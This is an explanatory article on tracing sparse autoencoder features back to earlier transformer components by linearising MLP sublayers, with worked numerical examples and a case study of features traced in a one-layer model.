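# Tracing sparse autoencoder features to earlier components by linearising MLP sublayers

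## Sparse autoencoder features and the MLP sublayers that compute them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. An SAE feature is one unit of the autoencoder together with its directions. Many features are active only on inputs that a person can describe, such as a particular token or subject, which makes them useful in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to break trained networks down into parts people can understand.

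Researchers trace a feature to learn how the model computes it, because knowing when it is active does not show this. Tracing divides the feature's value on a given input among earlier parts of the model, such as the token embeddings, the attention heads and the features of earlier layers. No exact division exists for features that come out of an MLP sublayer, one of the two building blocks of a transformer layer, but researchers can approximate one by replacing the sublayer with a linear function that matches it near one input.

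### The residual stream and attention heads

A transformer language model cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and maps each token to a vector, its embedding. A series of layers then updates the vector at every token position, and each layer consists of an attention sublayer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. Neither sublayer overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write for layer $l$ and position $t$ as

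$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big),$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads of the layer. Unrolling these equations shows that the vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and they describe sublayers as reading from it and writing to it.

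The sum matters because a dot product distributes over it. Suppose some quantity $q$ depends on the stream only through a fixed direction $v$, so that $q = v \cdot x$. If $x = e + c_1 + \dots + c_n$, with $e$ the embedding and the $c_j$ the outputs of earlier components, then

$$q = v \cdot e + v \cdot c_1 + \dots + v \cdot c_n .$$

Each term is the share of one component, and the shares add up to $q$ with nothing left over.

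Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. The heads of a sublayer run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream separately, so each head counts as a component of its own. Leaving out biases, the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The numbers $A_{ij}$ form the attention pattern, a set of non-negative weights that sum to one over the current and earlier positions and determine how much the head takes from each. Elhage and colleagues call the part of the head that computes these weights the QK circuit, after the "query" and "key" vectors whose dot products give the attention scores. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is the OV circuit ("output" and "value"), and it determines what the head moves from the positions it attends to.

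Holding the attention pattern fixed at its recorded values for an input makes the head a linear function of the residual streams at the source positions, so its output splits further into one term per source token. This decomposition does not explain the pattern itself, which depends nonlinearly on the residual stream through a softmax. It therefore gives no credit to a component that matters only because it changes where a head attends.

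### Neurons, GELU and LayerNorm

The MLP sublayer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the normalised stream $\hat{x}$ by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by an output matrix:

$$a = \text{GELU}(W_{\text{in}} \hat{x} + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, a + b_{\text{out}} .$$

Each entry of $a$ is the activation of one neuron. Elhage and colleagues say that an MLP sublayer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and they estimate that MLP sublayers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

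*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines the GELU activation function as $\text{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. GELU is close to $x$ for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative inputs, like the older ReLU function, $\max(x, 0)$, but it bends smoothly near zero where ReLU has a sharp corner. Its second derivative is $\varphi(x)(2 - x^2)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, and is sizeable only within a few units of zero. Small changes to a neuron's input therefore have an almost linear effect when the input is 5 or −5, but not when it is near zero.

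LayerNorm is the operation that turns $x$ into $\hat{x}$. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training. It computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the entries of a single vector, then applies a learned gain $g$ and bias $b$:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{g}{\sigma} \odot (x - \mu) + b .$$

Transformers of the kind Elhage and colleagues studied apply LayerNorm each time a sublayer reads from the residual stream. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the gain are fixed linear operations, so division by the standard deviation $\sigma$ is the only nonlinear step. For a given input, $\sigma$ is a fixed number, so a split of the stream into components still holds after LayerNorm. But $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, so removing one component changes the scale of all the others, and that component's share in the split need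 not equal the effect of removing it.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Neurons are often poor units for explaining an MLP sublayer because a single neuron can represent several things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work if few features are active at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover those combinations.

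Given an activation vector $a$, the SAE computes one number per feature and then rebuilds $a$ from those numbers:

$$f_i(a) = \text{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (a - b_d) + b_i\big), \qquad a \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(a)\, d_i .$$

Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the $f_i$. The L1 penalty pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their autoencoders ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 features in detail.

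Every feature thus has two vectors, an encoder direction $w_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$, which can differ. The dot product of $w_i$ with the activations determines how active the feature is, and the autoencoder adds $d_i$, scaled by that activity, to its reconstruction. Tracing uses the encoder direction to explain why a feature is active and the decoder direction to find what it passes on to later layers.

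The ReLU sets all negative values to zero, which removes variation in inactive features. Researchers therefore usually trace the pre-activation, which is the value before the ReLU, or the raw score $w_i \cdot a$, which is the pre-activation without the bias.

### Why a feature on an MLP has no exact split

How a feature's raw score breaks down depends on where the SAE was trained. If researchers train it on the residual stream, the raw score is $w_i \cdot x$, which divides exactly among the embedding, the attention heads and the earlier MLP sublayers. This split is exact for only one step back, because each earlier MLP sublayer appears in the sum as a single term, and explaining that term requires going through the sublayer's neurons.

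An SAE trained on neuron activations meets the neurons at once. Writing $w_{ik}$ for the $k$-th entry of the encoder direction and $u_k$ for the input weights of neuron $k$, the raw score is

$$w_i \cdot a = \sum_k w_{ik}\, \text{GELU}(u_k \cdot \hat{x} + b_k) .$$

Training the autoencoder on the sublayer's output changes little. The output matrix is linear, so a feature's score is still a weighted sum over neurons, with weights $W_{\text{out}}^{\top} w_i$.

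The input to each GELU is a linear function of the normalised residual stream, so it splits exactly into a sum of terms from earlier components. Elhage and colleagues derive this split for a one-layer model, with one term for the token embedding and one for each attention head. They also state that the GELU prevents them from extending the linear treatment through the MLP, and they suggest understanding neurons one by one instead. This would work for a feature that reads a single neuron. However, SAE features are typically combinations of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, as Dunefsky and colleagues point out. One head may also push some of those neurons up and others down.

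The problem arises even with a single neuron. Suppose the embedding contributes 1 to its input, an attention head contributes another 1, and the bias is zero. The output is GELU(2), about 1.95. Removing either component leaves GELU(1), about 0.84, and so lowers the output by 1.11. The two reductions add up to 2.23, which is more than the neuron's whole output. Crediting each component with the output it produces alone gives a total of only 1.68, which is too little. Neither rule is wrong, because a curved function has no unique division of its output among its inputs. A dense feature adds up hundreds or thousands of such functions.

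### Measuring contributions by intervention

Instead of calculating how much of a feature's value comes from a component, one can change the component and measure how the feature responds. The general technique is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as overwriting some activations during a run of the model and observing the effect. The paper is concerned with effects on the model's output, but one can measure the effect on a feature's pre-activation just as well.

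**Zero ablation** replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It is the simplest choice and needs no second input. However, zero is an arbitrary value, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that using it can lead to activations far from those the model normally produces.

**Resample ablation** replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. It deletes only the information that differs between the two inputs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" tests for information about the landmark without changing the language of the prompt. A single resample can mislead, so *The Hydra Effect* (2023) recommends averaging the effects over many resamples.

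**Path patching** changes the output that one component receives from another, while the rest of the model receives the original output. Ordinary patching of an attention head changes the input to every later component, so its effect on a feature may pass through other heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced path patching for attention heads, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths through a network.

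**Attribution patching** estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient. If $m$ is the measured quantity and a patch would change an activation from $a$ to $a'$, the estimate is $(a' - a) \cdot \partial m / \partial a$. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, two forward passes and one backward pass replace a separate run for each patch.

For the example neuron, the slope of GELU at an input of 2 is about 1.09, so attribution patching predicts that removing the head will lower the output by 1.09. The true drop is 1.11. For removing the head and the embedding together, it predicts a drop of 2.17, but the true drop is 1.95. The error grows with the size of the change and with how much GELU curves over that range.

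Interventions do not provide a unique way to divide an effect among components either. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that responds only if two earlier ones are both active. Disrupting either one removes the response, so each appears responsible for all of it. If one active input is enough and both are active, disrupting either one alone changes nothing, so neither appears to contribute. The result also depends on the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work that researchers often leave these choices implicit. An intervention gives the true effect of one specified change, so it is the natural check on an attribution, provided the attribution is meant to predict the effect of that same change.

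The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Sweeping over the heads of a small attention sublayer takes only eight or twelve runs, but a full account of a feature also needs to cover which tokens could activate it and which earlier features feed it, and there are many candidates for both. The models of Elhage and colleagues had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Path patching each token's embedding into the MLP sublayer takes 50,000 evaluations for one feature at one position in one prompt, or 5 million for 100 prompts. An earlier layer with a dictionary as large as the biggest that Bricken and colleagues trained would need 131,072 evaluations per prompt. In a one-layer model each evaluation can take little computation, because only the MLP sublayer and the encoder have to run again. In a deep model, with many layers between the change and the feature, it takes much more. A gradient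 taken once at the MLP's input replaces all of these runs with dot products, but it treats the sublayer as linear.

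## How a feature is pulled back through an MLP sublayer

If an MLP sublayer were a single matrix $W$, tracing a feature back through it would take one multiplication. A feature with encoder direction $w$ would have the raw score $w \cdot Wx = (W^\top w) \cdot x$, where $x$ is the sublayer's input. Since $W^\top w$ lies in the input space, the score could be split among the embedding, the attention heads and the earlier sublayers, like any other dot product with the residual stream. A real MLP sublayer is nonlinear, but its gradient at a particular input gives a matrix that is accurate for small changes around that input.

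### The pulled-back vector

Let $g(x) = w \cdot \text{MLP}(x)$ be the raw score as a function of the sublayer's input $x$, and let $r = W_{\text{out}}^\top w$ be the weights with which the feature reads the neurons. (If the autoencoder was trained on neuron activations, $r$ is the encoder direction itself.) With $u_k$ and $b_k$ as the input weights and bias of neuron $k$,

$$g(x) = \sum_k r_k\, \text{GELU}(z_k) + w \cdot b_{\text{out}}, \qquad z_k = u_k \cdot x + b_k .$$

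The tangent linearisation picks a base point $x_0$, usually the sublayer's input at one token of one prompt, and keeps the first-order part of the Taylor expansion:

$$g(x) \approx g(x_0) + n \cdot (x - x_0), \qquad n = \nabla g(x_0) = \sum_k r_k\, \text{GELU}'(z_k)\, u_k = W_{\text{in}}^\top D\, W_{\text{out}}^\top w .$$

Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing each neuron's slope at the base point, $\text{GELU}'(z) = \Phi(z) + z\varphi(z)$. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to compute the pulled-back vector $n$.

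The activation function's slope is close to 0 for a neuron with a strongly negative input, exactly one half at zero, and close to 1 for a strongly positive input. Its full range is about −0.13 to 1.13. The pulled-back vector is therefore a weighted sum of the neurons' input weights, in which neurons that are off at the base point contribute almost nothing. Two base points give almost the same vector if the same neurons are on at both, but the vectors can point in unrelated directions if different neurons are on.

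In a real model, LayerNorm comes between the residual stream and $x$. Freezing LayerNorm, which means treating its divisor as a constant, adds only fixed linear steps to the pull-back, while differentiating through LayerNorm gives a different vector. From here on, $n$ is the vector after either of these two steps, so it applies directly to the residual stream, and the biases $b_k$ include LayerNorm's bias.

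An example with two neurons and a two-dimensional stream is small enough to calculate by hand. $W_{\text{in}}$ is the identity, all biases are zero, there is no LayerNorm, and the feature weights the neurons by $r = (1, 2)$. The token embedding contributes $(1, -0.5)$ to the stream and an attention head contributes $(0.5, 1)$, which sum to the base point $(1.5, 0.5)$. The raw score is GELU(1.5) + 2 GELU(0.5), or 1.40 + 0.69 = 2.09. The GELU slopes at the base point are 1.13 and 0.87, and multiplying each by its weight in $r$ gives $n = (1.13, 1.73)$.

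### Observable propagation

The technique comes from observable propagation, which Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) designed to explain a model's output instead of its SAE features. They start from an observable, a fixed weighting of the logits, which are the model's scores for each possible next token. An observable with weight 1 on " she" and −1 on " he" measures how strongly the model favours one pronoun over the other. The algorithm carries this weighting backwards along a chosen path through the model:

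1. Multiply the observable by the transpose of the unembedding matrix, which maps the final residual stream to logits. If a LayerNorm comes before the unembedding, take the gradient through it as well.
2. At each attention head on the path, multiply the current vector by the transpose of the head's $W_{OV}$ matrix.
3. At each nonlinear step $f$ on the path, replace the current vector $y$ with the gradient of $y \cdot f(x)$ at a suitable base point.
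4. Stop at the start of the path. The vector that remains is the direction whose dot product with the activations there approximates the observable.

Tracing an SAE feature uses the same middle two steps but starts from the feature's encoder direction instead of the observable. The backward pass begins at the output of the feature's MLP sublayer.

Dunefsky and Cohan also choose the base point differently because they worried about saturation, where the gradient far out in one direction may be tiny and may even point in a direction inconsistent with the gradient elsewhere. They use one input with a clearly negative score and another with a clearly positive one. For the difference between " her" and " him", these could be a prompt with a male name and a prompt with a female name. An MLP is continuous, so the score must be zero somewhere on the line between the two activations. They find such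 a point by constrained optimisation and take the gradient there.

For an SAE feature, a raw score of zero has no comparable meaning, since the encoder bias sets the score at which the feature switches on. Researchers who trace SAE features have instead mostly taken the gradient at a token from real text on which the feature is strongly active. This base point is suited to explaining why the feature is active at that token, but it does not protect against saturation.

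Dunefsky and Cohan tested the head step of the algorithm on GPT-Neo-1.3B, a language model with 24 layers of 16 heads. A head with a long pulled-back vector should matter to the output, other things being equal. For the " she"/" he" observable, three of the four heads with the longest vectors had the three largest effects under path patching, and the same held for " her"/" him". But the head with the longest vector for " she"/" he" had no large effect, possibly because of where it attends. The result supports pulling vectors back through heads, but the experiment doesn't test the linearisation of MLPs because the ranked paths ran straight from each head to the output.

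### Scores for components, tokens and source positions

Once a feature has a vector $n$ in the residual stream, the sum described in the previous section applies to it. Direct score attribution credits each component with $n \cdot c$, where $c$ is the component's output. In the two-neuron example, the head receives $0.5 \times 1.13 + 1 \times 1.73 = 2.30$, and the embedding receives $1 \times 1.13 - 0.5 \times 1.73 = 0.26$. In a full model, the components also include position embeddings, earlier MLP sublayers and the bias of each attention sublayer.

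The score $n \cdot c$ estimates how far $g$ would fall if we subtracted $c$ from the input of this one MLP and left everything else unchanged, which is zero ablation restricted to a single path. For a resample ablation, the corresponding estimate is $n \cdot (c - c')$, where $c'$ is the component's output on the other input. The result of a resample ablation could differ from $n \cdot c$ even if the MLP were linear, because $n \cdot c$ predicts the effect of a different ablation.

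De-embedding applies the same dot product to tokens that are not in the prompt. If the columns of $W_E$ are the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary, then

$$W_E^\top n$$

holds one score per token, and sorting it lists the tokens that should push the feature up most when they stand at the current position. For 50,000 tokens and a 512-dimensional stream this takes about 26 million multiplications, a fraction of a second's work, in place of the 50,000 path-patching runs per prompt.

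De-embedding extrapolates the linearisation a long way, because replacing one token with another changes the residual stream a lot. Suppose the two-neuron model has a second token with embedding $(-1, 1)$. Its de-embedding score is 0.61, against 0.26 for the original token, so the linearisation predicts that replacing the original token with it will raise the feature's score by 0.35. The score actually rises by 1.66, from 2.09 to 3.75. The linearisation ranks the two tokens correctly but underestimates the gap by a factor of nearly five. De-embedding is therefore better for proposing candidate tokens to run through the model than for predicting how active the feature will be on them.

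For an attention head, Dunefsky and colleagues carry the vector one step further back. They hold the attention weights fixed, and the credit of a head at position $i$ for source position $j$ is

$$A_{ij}\; n \cdot (W_{OV}\, x_j) = A_{ij}\; (W_{OV}^\top n) \cdot x_j ,$$

and these credits add up to the head's direct score attribution. Say the head in the example attends with weight 0.8 to a token that yields $W_{OV}\, x_j = (0.5, 1.5)$, and with weight 0.2 to a token that yields $(0.5, -1)$. The first source token then receives 2.53 and the second −0.23, for a total of 2.30.

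The vector $W_{OV}^\top n$ behaves like a feature direction at the source position. Its de-embedding, $W_E^\top W_{OV}^\top n$, ranks tokens by how much they would raise the feature if the head attended to them equally. A token can therefore rank high but contribute nothing, because the head never attends to it from the relevant position. To check this, one must separately compute the query–key scores between the tokens.

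Holding attention weights fixed leaves out components that only affect where the head attends. Dunefsky and colleagues accept this because they find the OV circuit extremely informative on its own.

### Earlier features and longer paths

In a model with several layers, some of the components to be credited are earlier MLP sublayers, and each may have a sparse autoencoder of its own. Let an earlier autoencoder have feature activities $f_m$, decoder directions $d_m$, decoder bias $b_d$ and reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. The credit of the earlier sublayer then splits exactly:

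$$n \cdot \text{MLP}_{\text{earlier}} = n \cdot b_d + \sum_m f_m\, (n \cdot d_m) + n \cdot \varepsilon .$$

$n \cdot d_m$ is the virtual weight between the earlier feature $m$ and the later feature. Multiplying it by the activity $f_m$ gives the earlier feature's contribution on this input. As with de-embedding, one can compute the virtual weights of all earlier features at once, including those that are inactive on the prompt. The error term can receive a large share of the attribution if the earlier autoencoder fails to reconstruct something that the later feature depends on.

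Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, write out the same quantity for all pairs of features at once. They place one autoencoder on the input of an MLP sublayer and another on its output. With the encoder directions of the output autoencoder as the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the decoder directions of the input autoencoder as the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the matrix of derivatives between active features is

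$$W_{\text{enc}}\, W_{\text{out}}\, D\, W_{\text{in}}\, W_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each row of the matrix is one feature's pulled-back vector multiplied by every decoder direction. With 32,000 features on each side, the full matrix would have about a billion entries for every token. Their autoencoders keep only the $k$ most active features per token, with $k = 32$ in most of their experiments, so only the $k \times k$ block for those features is needed. Deriving the formula by hand reduced the work from $k$ backward passes to three matrix multiplications.

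A trace can also go through the earlier MLP instead of stopping at its features. The pulled-back vector of the later sublayer takes the place of the encoder direction, and the procedure repeats with the slopes recorded in the earlier sublayer:

$$n_{\text{earlier}} = W_{\text{in}}^\top D\, W_{\text{out}}^\top\, n_{\text{later}} ,$$

where all three matrices belong to the earlier sublayer. Heads on the path contribute a factor $A_{ij} W_{OV}^\top$ in the same way. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this kind of backward recursion computes input-times-gradient, an older attribution method that multiplies an input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. Restricting the recursion to one path at a time adds information that a single overall gradient lacks, since two paths with large opposite effects would cancel in the total.

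The number of paths to a feature grows quickly with depth. In a model with eight heads per layer, an embedding can reach a feature of the second MLP by $9 \times 2 \times 9 = 162$ paths, ignoring the choice of source tokens. This is because a path can go through any one of the eight heads in each attention sublayer or bypass them all, and can go through or bypass the first MLP. For a feature in the twelfth layer, there are about $6 \times 10^{14}$ paths, which is too many to list, so Dunefsky and colleagues search greedily. They extend each path in the current set by one step, keep a fixed number with the highest attributions, and repeat. This search would miss a large group of individually weak paths.

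Errors also build up along a path. When the input to the earlier MLP changes, the curvature of that sublayer causes an error, which $n_{\text{later}}$ passes on. The changed output then enters the later sublayer, whose curvature adds another error.

An experiment by Dunefsky and Cohan gives some idea of how far from linear a deep model is along such a vector. Their observable compared stereotypically female occupations ("nurse", "teacher", "secretary") with stereotypically male ones, in prompts such as "My friend [NAME] is an excellent". Its mean value was −2.95 for male names and 5.01 for female names. They pulled the observable back to the input of layer 6, along paths through several later MLPs. They shifted the activation of each male name along the resulting vector until its dot product with the vector matched that of a female name. The mean rose by 2.40, to −0.55. When they doubled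 the shift, it rose by 7.83, to 4.88. Both shifts moved the output in the predicted direction, but doubling the shift more than tripled the rise, which would only have doubled if the response were linear. MLPs may not account for all of the departure from linearity, because the attention patterns and LayerNorm divisors of later layers were also free to change.

### What comes from the input and what comes from the weights

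Several of these quantities are specific to the base point and don't describe the model in general, even though computing them needs no other activations. Each depends on the base point through the slopes in $D$ and, if the model has LayerNorm, through the LayerNorm divisor.

| Quantity | Formula | What it takes from the input, besides the base point |
|---|---|---|
| De-embedding | $W_E^\top n$ | Nothing |
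| De-embedding through a head | $W_E^\top W_{OV}^\top n$ | Nothing |
| Virtual weight | $n \cdot d_m$ | Nothing |
| Direct score attribution | $n \cdot c$ | The component's output |
| Score of a head and source token | $A_{ij}\,(W_{OV}^\top n) \cdot x_j$ | The attention weight and the source's residual stream |
| Contribution of an earlier feature | $f_m\,(n \cdot d_m)$ | The earlier feature's activity |

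Dunefsky and colleagues consider the dependence on the base point a serious defect. They imagine a later feature that, on one input, depends on an earlier feature for Polish surnames. Analysing that input does not show whether a feature for English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature might sometimes be active without activating it. They conclude that a gradient through the MLP cannot describe the sublayer's general behaviour, because the gradient changes from input to input.

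Virtual weights partly answer this, because they assign a score to the English-surname feature even though it is inactive on the prompt. However, the score depends on the slopes that the neurons had on a Polish surname, and an English surname may activate other neurons. How much this matters depends on how similar the pulled-back vectors are across the inputs that activate the feature being traced. If the vectors are nearly identical, a single one describes the feature's computation on all of those inputs, and the lists derived from it are general enough to help explain when the feature is active. The derivation does not guarantee this similarity, so one has to measure it for each feature.

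### The intercept

Direct score attributions usually do not add up to the raw score. Their sum is $n \cdot x_0$, and the tangent at $x_0$ need not pass through the origin. The GELU function satisfies $\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\text{GELU}'(z) - z^2\varphi(z)$, which gives the difference in closed form:

$$g(x_0) = n \cdot x_0 + \Big( \sum_k r_k\, \text{GELU}'(z_k)\, b_k + w \cdot b_{\text{out}} \Big) - \sum_k r_k\, z_k^2\, \varphi(z_k) .$$

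The bracketed term contains the biases. The last sum comes only from the curvature of GELU. In the two-neuron example, which has no biases, the attributions add up to 2.30 + 0.26 = 2.56. Adding the last sum, −0.47, gives the true score of 2.09.

For a single neuron, $z^2\varphi(z)$ has a maximum of about 0.29 at $z = \pm 1.41$. It is zero at $z = 0$ and approaches zero as $|z|$ grows. The total for a dense feature can still be large because hundreds of neurons may contribute to it.

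Differentiating through LayerNorm makes the mismatch extreme. Rescaling the whole stream barely changes LayerNorm's output, so the gradient has almost no component along $x_0$. The attributions therefore sum to about zero, and the intercept accounts for nearly the entire score.

The intercept belongs to no component, so it should be listed separately. An attribution divided by the raw score should not be read as a percentage, because the head in the example would then be responsible for 110 per cent of the score.

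Even without an intercept, attributions can fail to predict the effect of removing a component. A ReLU neuron with no bias has no intercept, because both straight parts of its graph meet at the origin. Suppose such a neuron receives −1 from the embedding and 3 from a head. Its output is 2, and the attributions are −1 and 3, which sum to the output. Removing the embedding raises the output by 1, which matches its attribution, but removing the head lowers the output by 2 rather than 3. The head's attribution is wrong because removing the head takes the neuron's input below zero, where the slope changes from 1 to 0.

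### Where the error comes from

For a change $\delta$ to the sublayer's input, the next term of the Taylor expansion gives the leading error of the linear approximation:

$$g(x_0 + \delta) = g(x_0) + n \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k r_k\, (u_k \cdot \delta)^2\, \text{GELU}''(z_k) + \dots$$

Three factors determine how much error a neuron causes: the weight $r_k$ with which the feature reads it, the square of the distance $u_k \cdot \delta$ by which the change moves its input, and its curvature $\text{GELU}''(z_k) = \varphi(z_k)(2 - z_k^2)$. The curvature is 0.80 at $z_k = 0$, zero at about $\pm 1.41$, −0.11 at $\pm 2$, and −0.002 at $\pm 4$. Among neurons with the same weight whose inputs move by the same small amount, one that starts at 0 causes about seven times as much error as one that starts at 2, and more than 400 times as much as one that starts at 4. Most of the error for small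 changes therefore comes from neurons whose inputs are near zero.

Ablations are rarely small changes, and for large changes the curvature at the base point can be a poor guide to the linearisation error. A neuron with an input of 5 has almost no curvature there. If removing a component lowers its input to −5, the tangent predicts that its output will fall by 10, but it falls by 5. Replacing $z_k$ in the second-order term with a suitable value between the neuron's old and new inputs makes the formula exact, so the error depends on the curvature across that whole range. Large errors are most likely for neurons whose inputs start near zero or cross it.

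The errors of different neurons can also offset each other. Near zero the curvature is positive, so the true value lies above the tangent for a neuron with positive $r_k$ and below it for one with negative $r_k$. A feature with many weights of both signs may therefore have a smaller total error than the errors of its individual neurons would suggest, although the formula alone does not guarantee this.

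The two-neuron example shows how concentrated the error can be. Removing the head takes the stream from $(1.5, 0.5)$ to $(1, -0.5)$ (totals are from unrounded figures):

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input with the head | 1.5 | 0.5 | |
| Input without the head | 1.0 | −0.5 | |
| Predicted fall in the score | 0.56 | 1.73 | 2.30 |
| True fall in the score | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
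| Error of the prediction | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The attribution overstates the head's effect by 0.74, or almost half. The second neuron, which crosses zero, causes 99 per cent of this error. Including the second-order term would remove 0.61 of the error, lowering the prediction from 2.30 to 1.69. The embedding's attribution is 0.26, but removing the embedding lowers the score by only 0.06. The method correctly ranks the head far above the embedding and gets both signs right, but neither magnitude is reliable.

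The gradient can also be taken at $(1, -0.5)$, the stream before the head adds its output. The second neuron's slope is then 0.13 instead of 0.87, the pulled-back vector is $(1.08, 0.27)$, and the head's credit is 0.81. Adding the head's output raises the score by 1.56, the same amount that removing it takes away, so the gradient understates the effect when taken before the output is added and overstates it when taken after.

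## Four features traced in a one-layer transformer

A one-layer transformer is the easiest place to try the method because the residual stream at the MLP's input contains only the token embedding, the position embedding and the output of one attention sublayer. A pulled-back vector can therefore be traced to tokens in one or two steps. In the winter of 2023–24, a small team used the tangent linearisation to trace four features of a one-layer model and one feature of a two-layer model. They did the work in a two-week sprint on a research training programme and described it as preliminary and exploratory.

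### The model, the autoencoder and the choice of features

The one-layer model, GELU-1L, has a residual stream of 512 dimensions, eight attention heads and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. It was trained on 22 billion tokens, 80 per cent from web text and 20 per cent from Python code. The team reports that its MLP has 1,024 neurons, whereas *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, an account of sparse autoencoders trained on the same model, gives 2,048. The larger figure is probably right, because an MLP is usually four times as wide as the residual stream, but none of the four traces depends on it.

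The team used an autoencoder trained by Neel Nanda, which has 16,384 features and takes the neuron activations directly as input. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes autoencoders of this size on GELU-1L. About 60 per cent of their features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and these rare features did not seem interpretable. Among the remaining features, about 92 per cent were dense, meaning the ten neurons with the largest weights held less than 35 per cent of the squared decoder weights. Only about 4 per cent corresponded mostly to a single neuron. The last two figures describe decoder directions, but tracing starts from encoder directions. The median cosine similarity between a feature's two directions was only 0.5, so these figures are indirect evidence that the encoder directions are dense too.

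Because the autoencoder was trained on neuron activations, its features can also respond to directions that the MLP's output matrix discards. If 2,048 neurons write to a 512-dimensional stream, the matrix discards three quarters of the neuron space's dimensions. A significant fraction of each feature's encoder weights lay in the discarded part. Tracing a feature can explain when it is active, but some of what it detects may never reach the rest of the model.

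The team calls its choice of features relatively unprincipled. To guide the choice, it computed an F1 score for pairs of features and tokens. The score is high only if the feature is active on most occurrences of the token and on little else.

- **Feature 8** was among the first features, in order of index, that were active often. The index has no meaning.
- **Feature 4542** was active mainly on one token, but only in very limited contexts.
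- **Feature 10996** was strongly active on one token, and on almost every occurrence of it.
- **Feature 4958** was chosen largely at random.

They finished every case they started, so no failed traces are missing from the set.

For each feature, they began with examples from a corpus of 1,638,400 tokens, cut into prompts of 128 tokens. They also looked at the feature's logit weights, which measure how much its decoder direction raises the score of each possible next token. Then they traced the feature from a token where it was strongly active. When a result looked odd, they could write a short prompt containing the relevant token and run the model on it.

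### An opening bracket and quotation mark

Feature 8 seemed easy to interpret. In its top examples, it activated on `('`, a single token that in Python often opens a list of arguments or a tuple whose first item is a string. The next token in most of these examples was "django", the name of a Python web framework. The model has no access to later tokens, but the feature raises the logit of "django" more than that of any other token, so it probably helps to predict "django".

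The de-embedding ranked `('` first, as expected. The letter ह, used in writing Hindi, also scored high. The team wondered whether this was a bug in the method, so they ran the model on a prompt containing the letter. The feature was active on ह, although less than on `('`.

A list of top examples could easily miss this, because it contains only the strongest activations and the letter is presumably rare in a corpus of web text and Python. De-embedding scores every token in the vocabulary, regardless of how often it occurs. In a model this small, running every token through the MLP would also have found the letter, without any approximation, so the case mainly shows that the approximate list identified a real effect.

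It is unclear why the feature responds to the letter. Similarity between the embeddings of ह and `('` does not seem to explain it, because the team found other tokens whose embeddings are closer to that of `('` but which do not activate the feature. They also could not tell whether the feature has two meanings or the autoencoder had failed to separate two things. Either way, the description "active on an opening bracket and quotation mark" is incomplete, because it does not predict the response to a Hindi letter. Bricken and colleagues want a feature's description to make sense on diverse inputs, possibly including artificial ones written to test it.

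Direct score attribution pointed to heads 0 and 3. On one example, head 0 contributed through a `':` token and `('` itself, and head 3 contributed through the closing token `"}),`. The de-embeddings through the two heads fit this pattern fairly well. The top tokens for head 0 included several that open a string or a list, along with line breaks followed by spaces, while those for head 3 included many closing tokens, such as `}),` and `')`. The team concluded that the heads supply evidence of a code context, particularly lists or tuples containing strings.

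The single quotation mark `'` also scored high in the de-embedding through head 0, but it contributed little on the example, apparently because the head attended to it only weakly. From the position of `('`, the head's score before the softmax was 51.15 for `'` and 63.86 for `':`. The softmax exponentiates these scores, so if they enter it as given, `':` receives about 330,000 times the weight of `'`.

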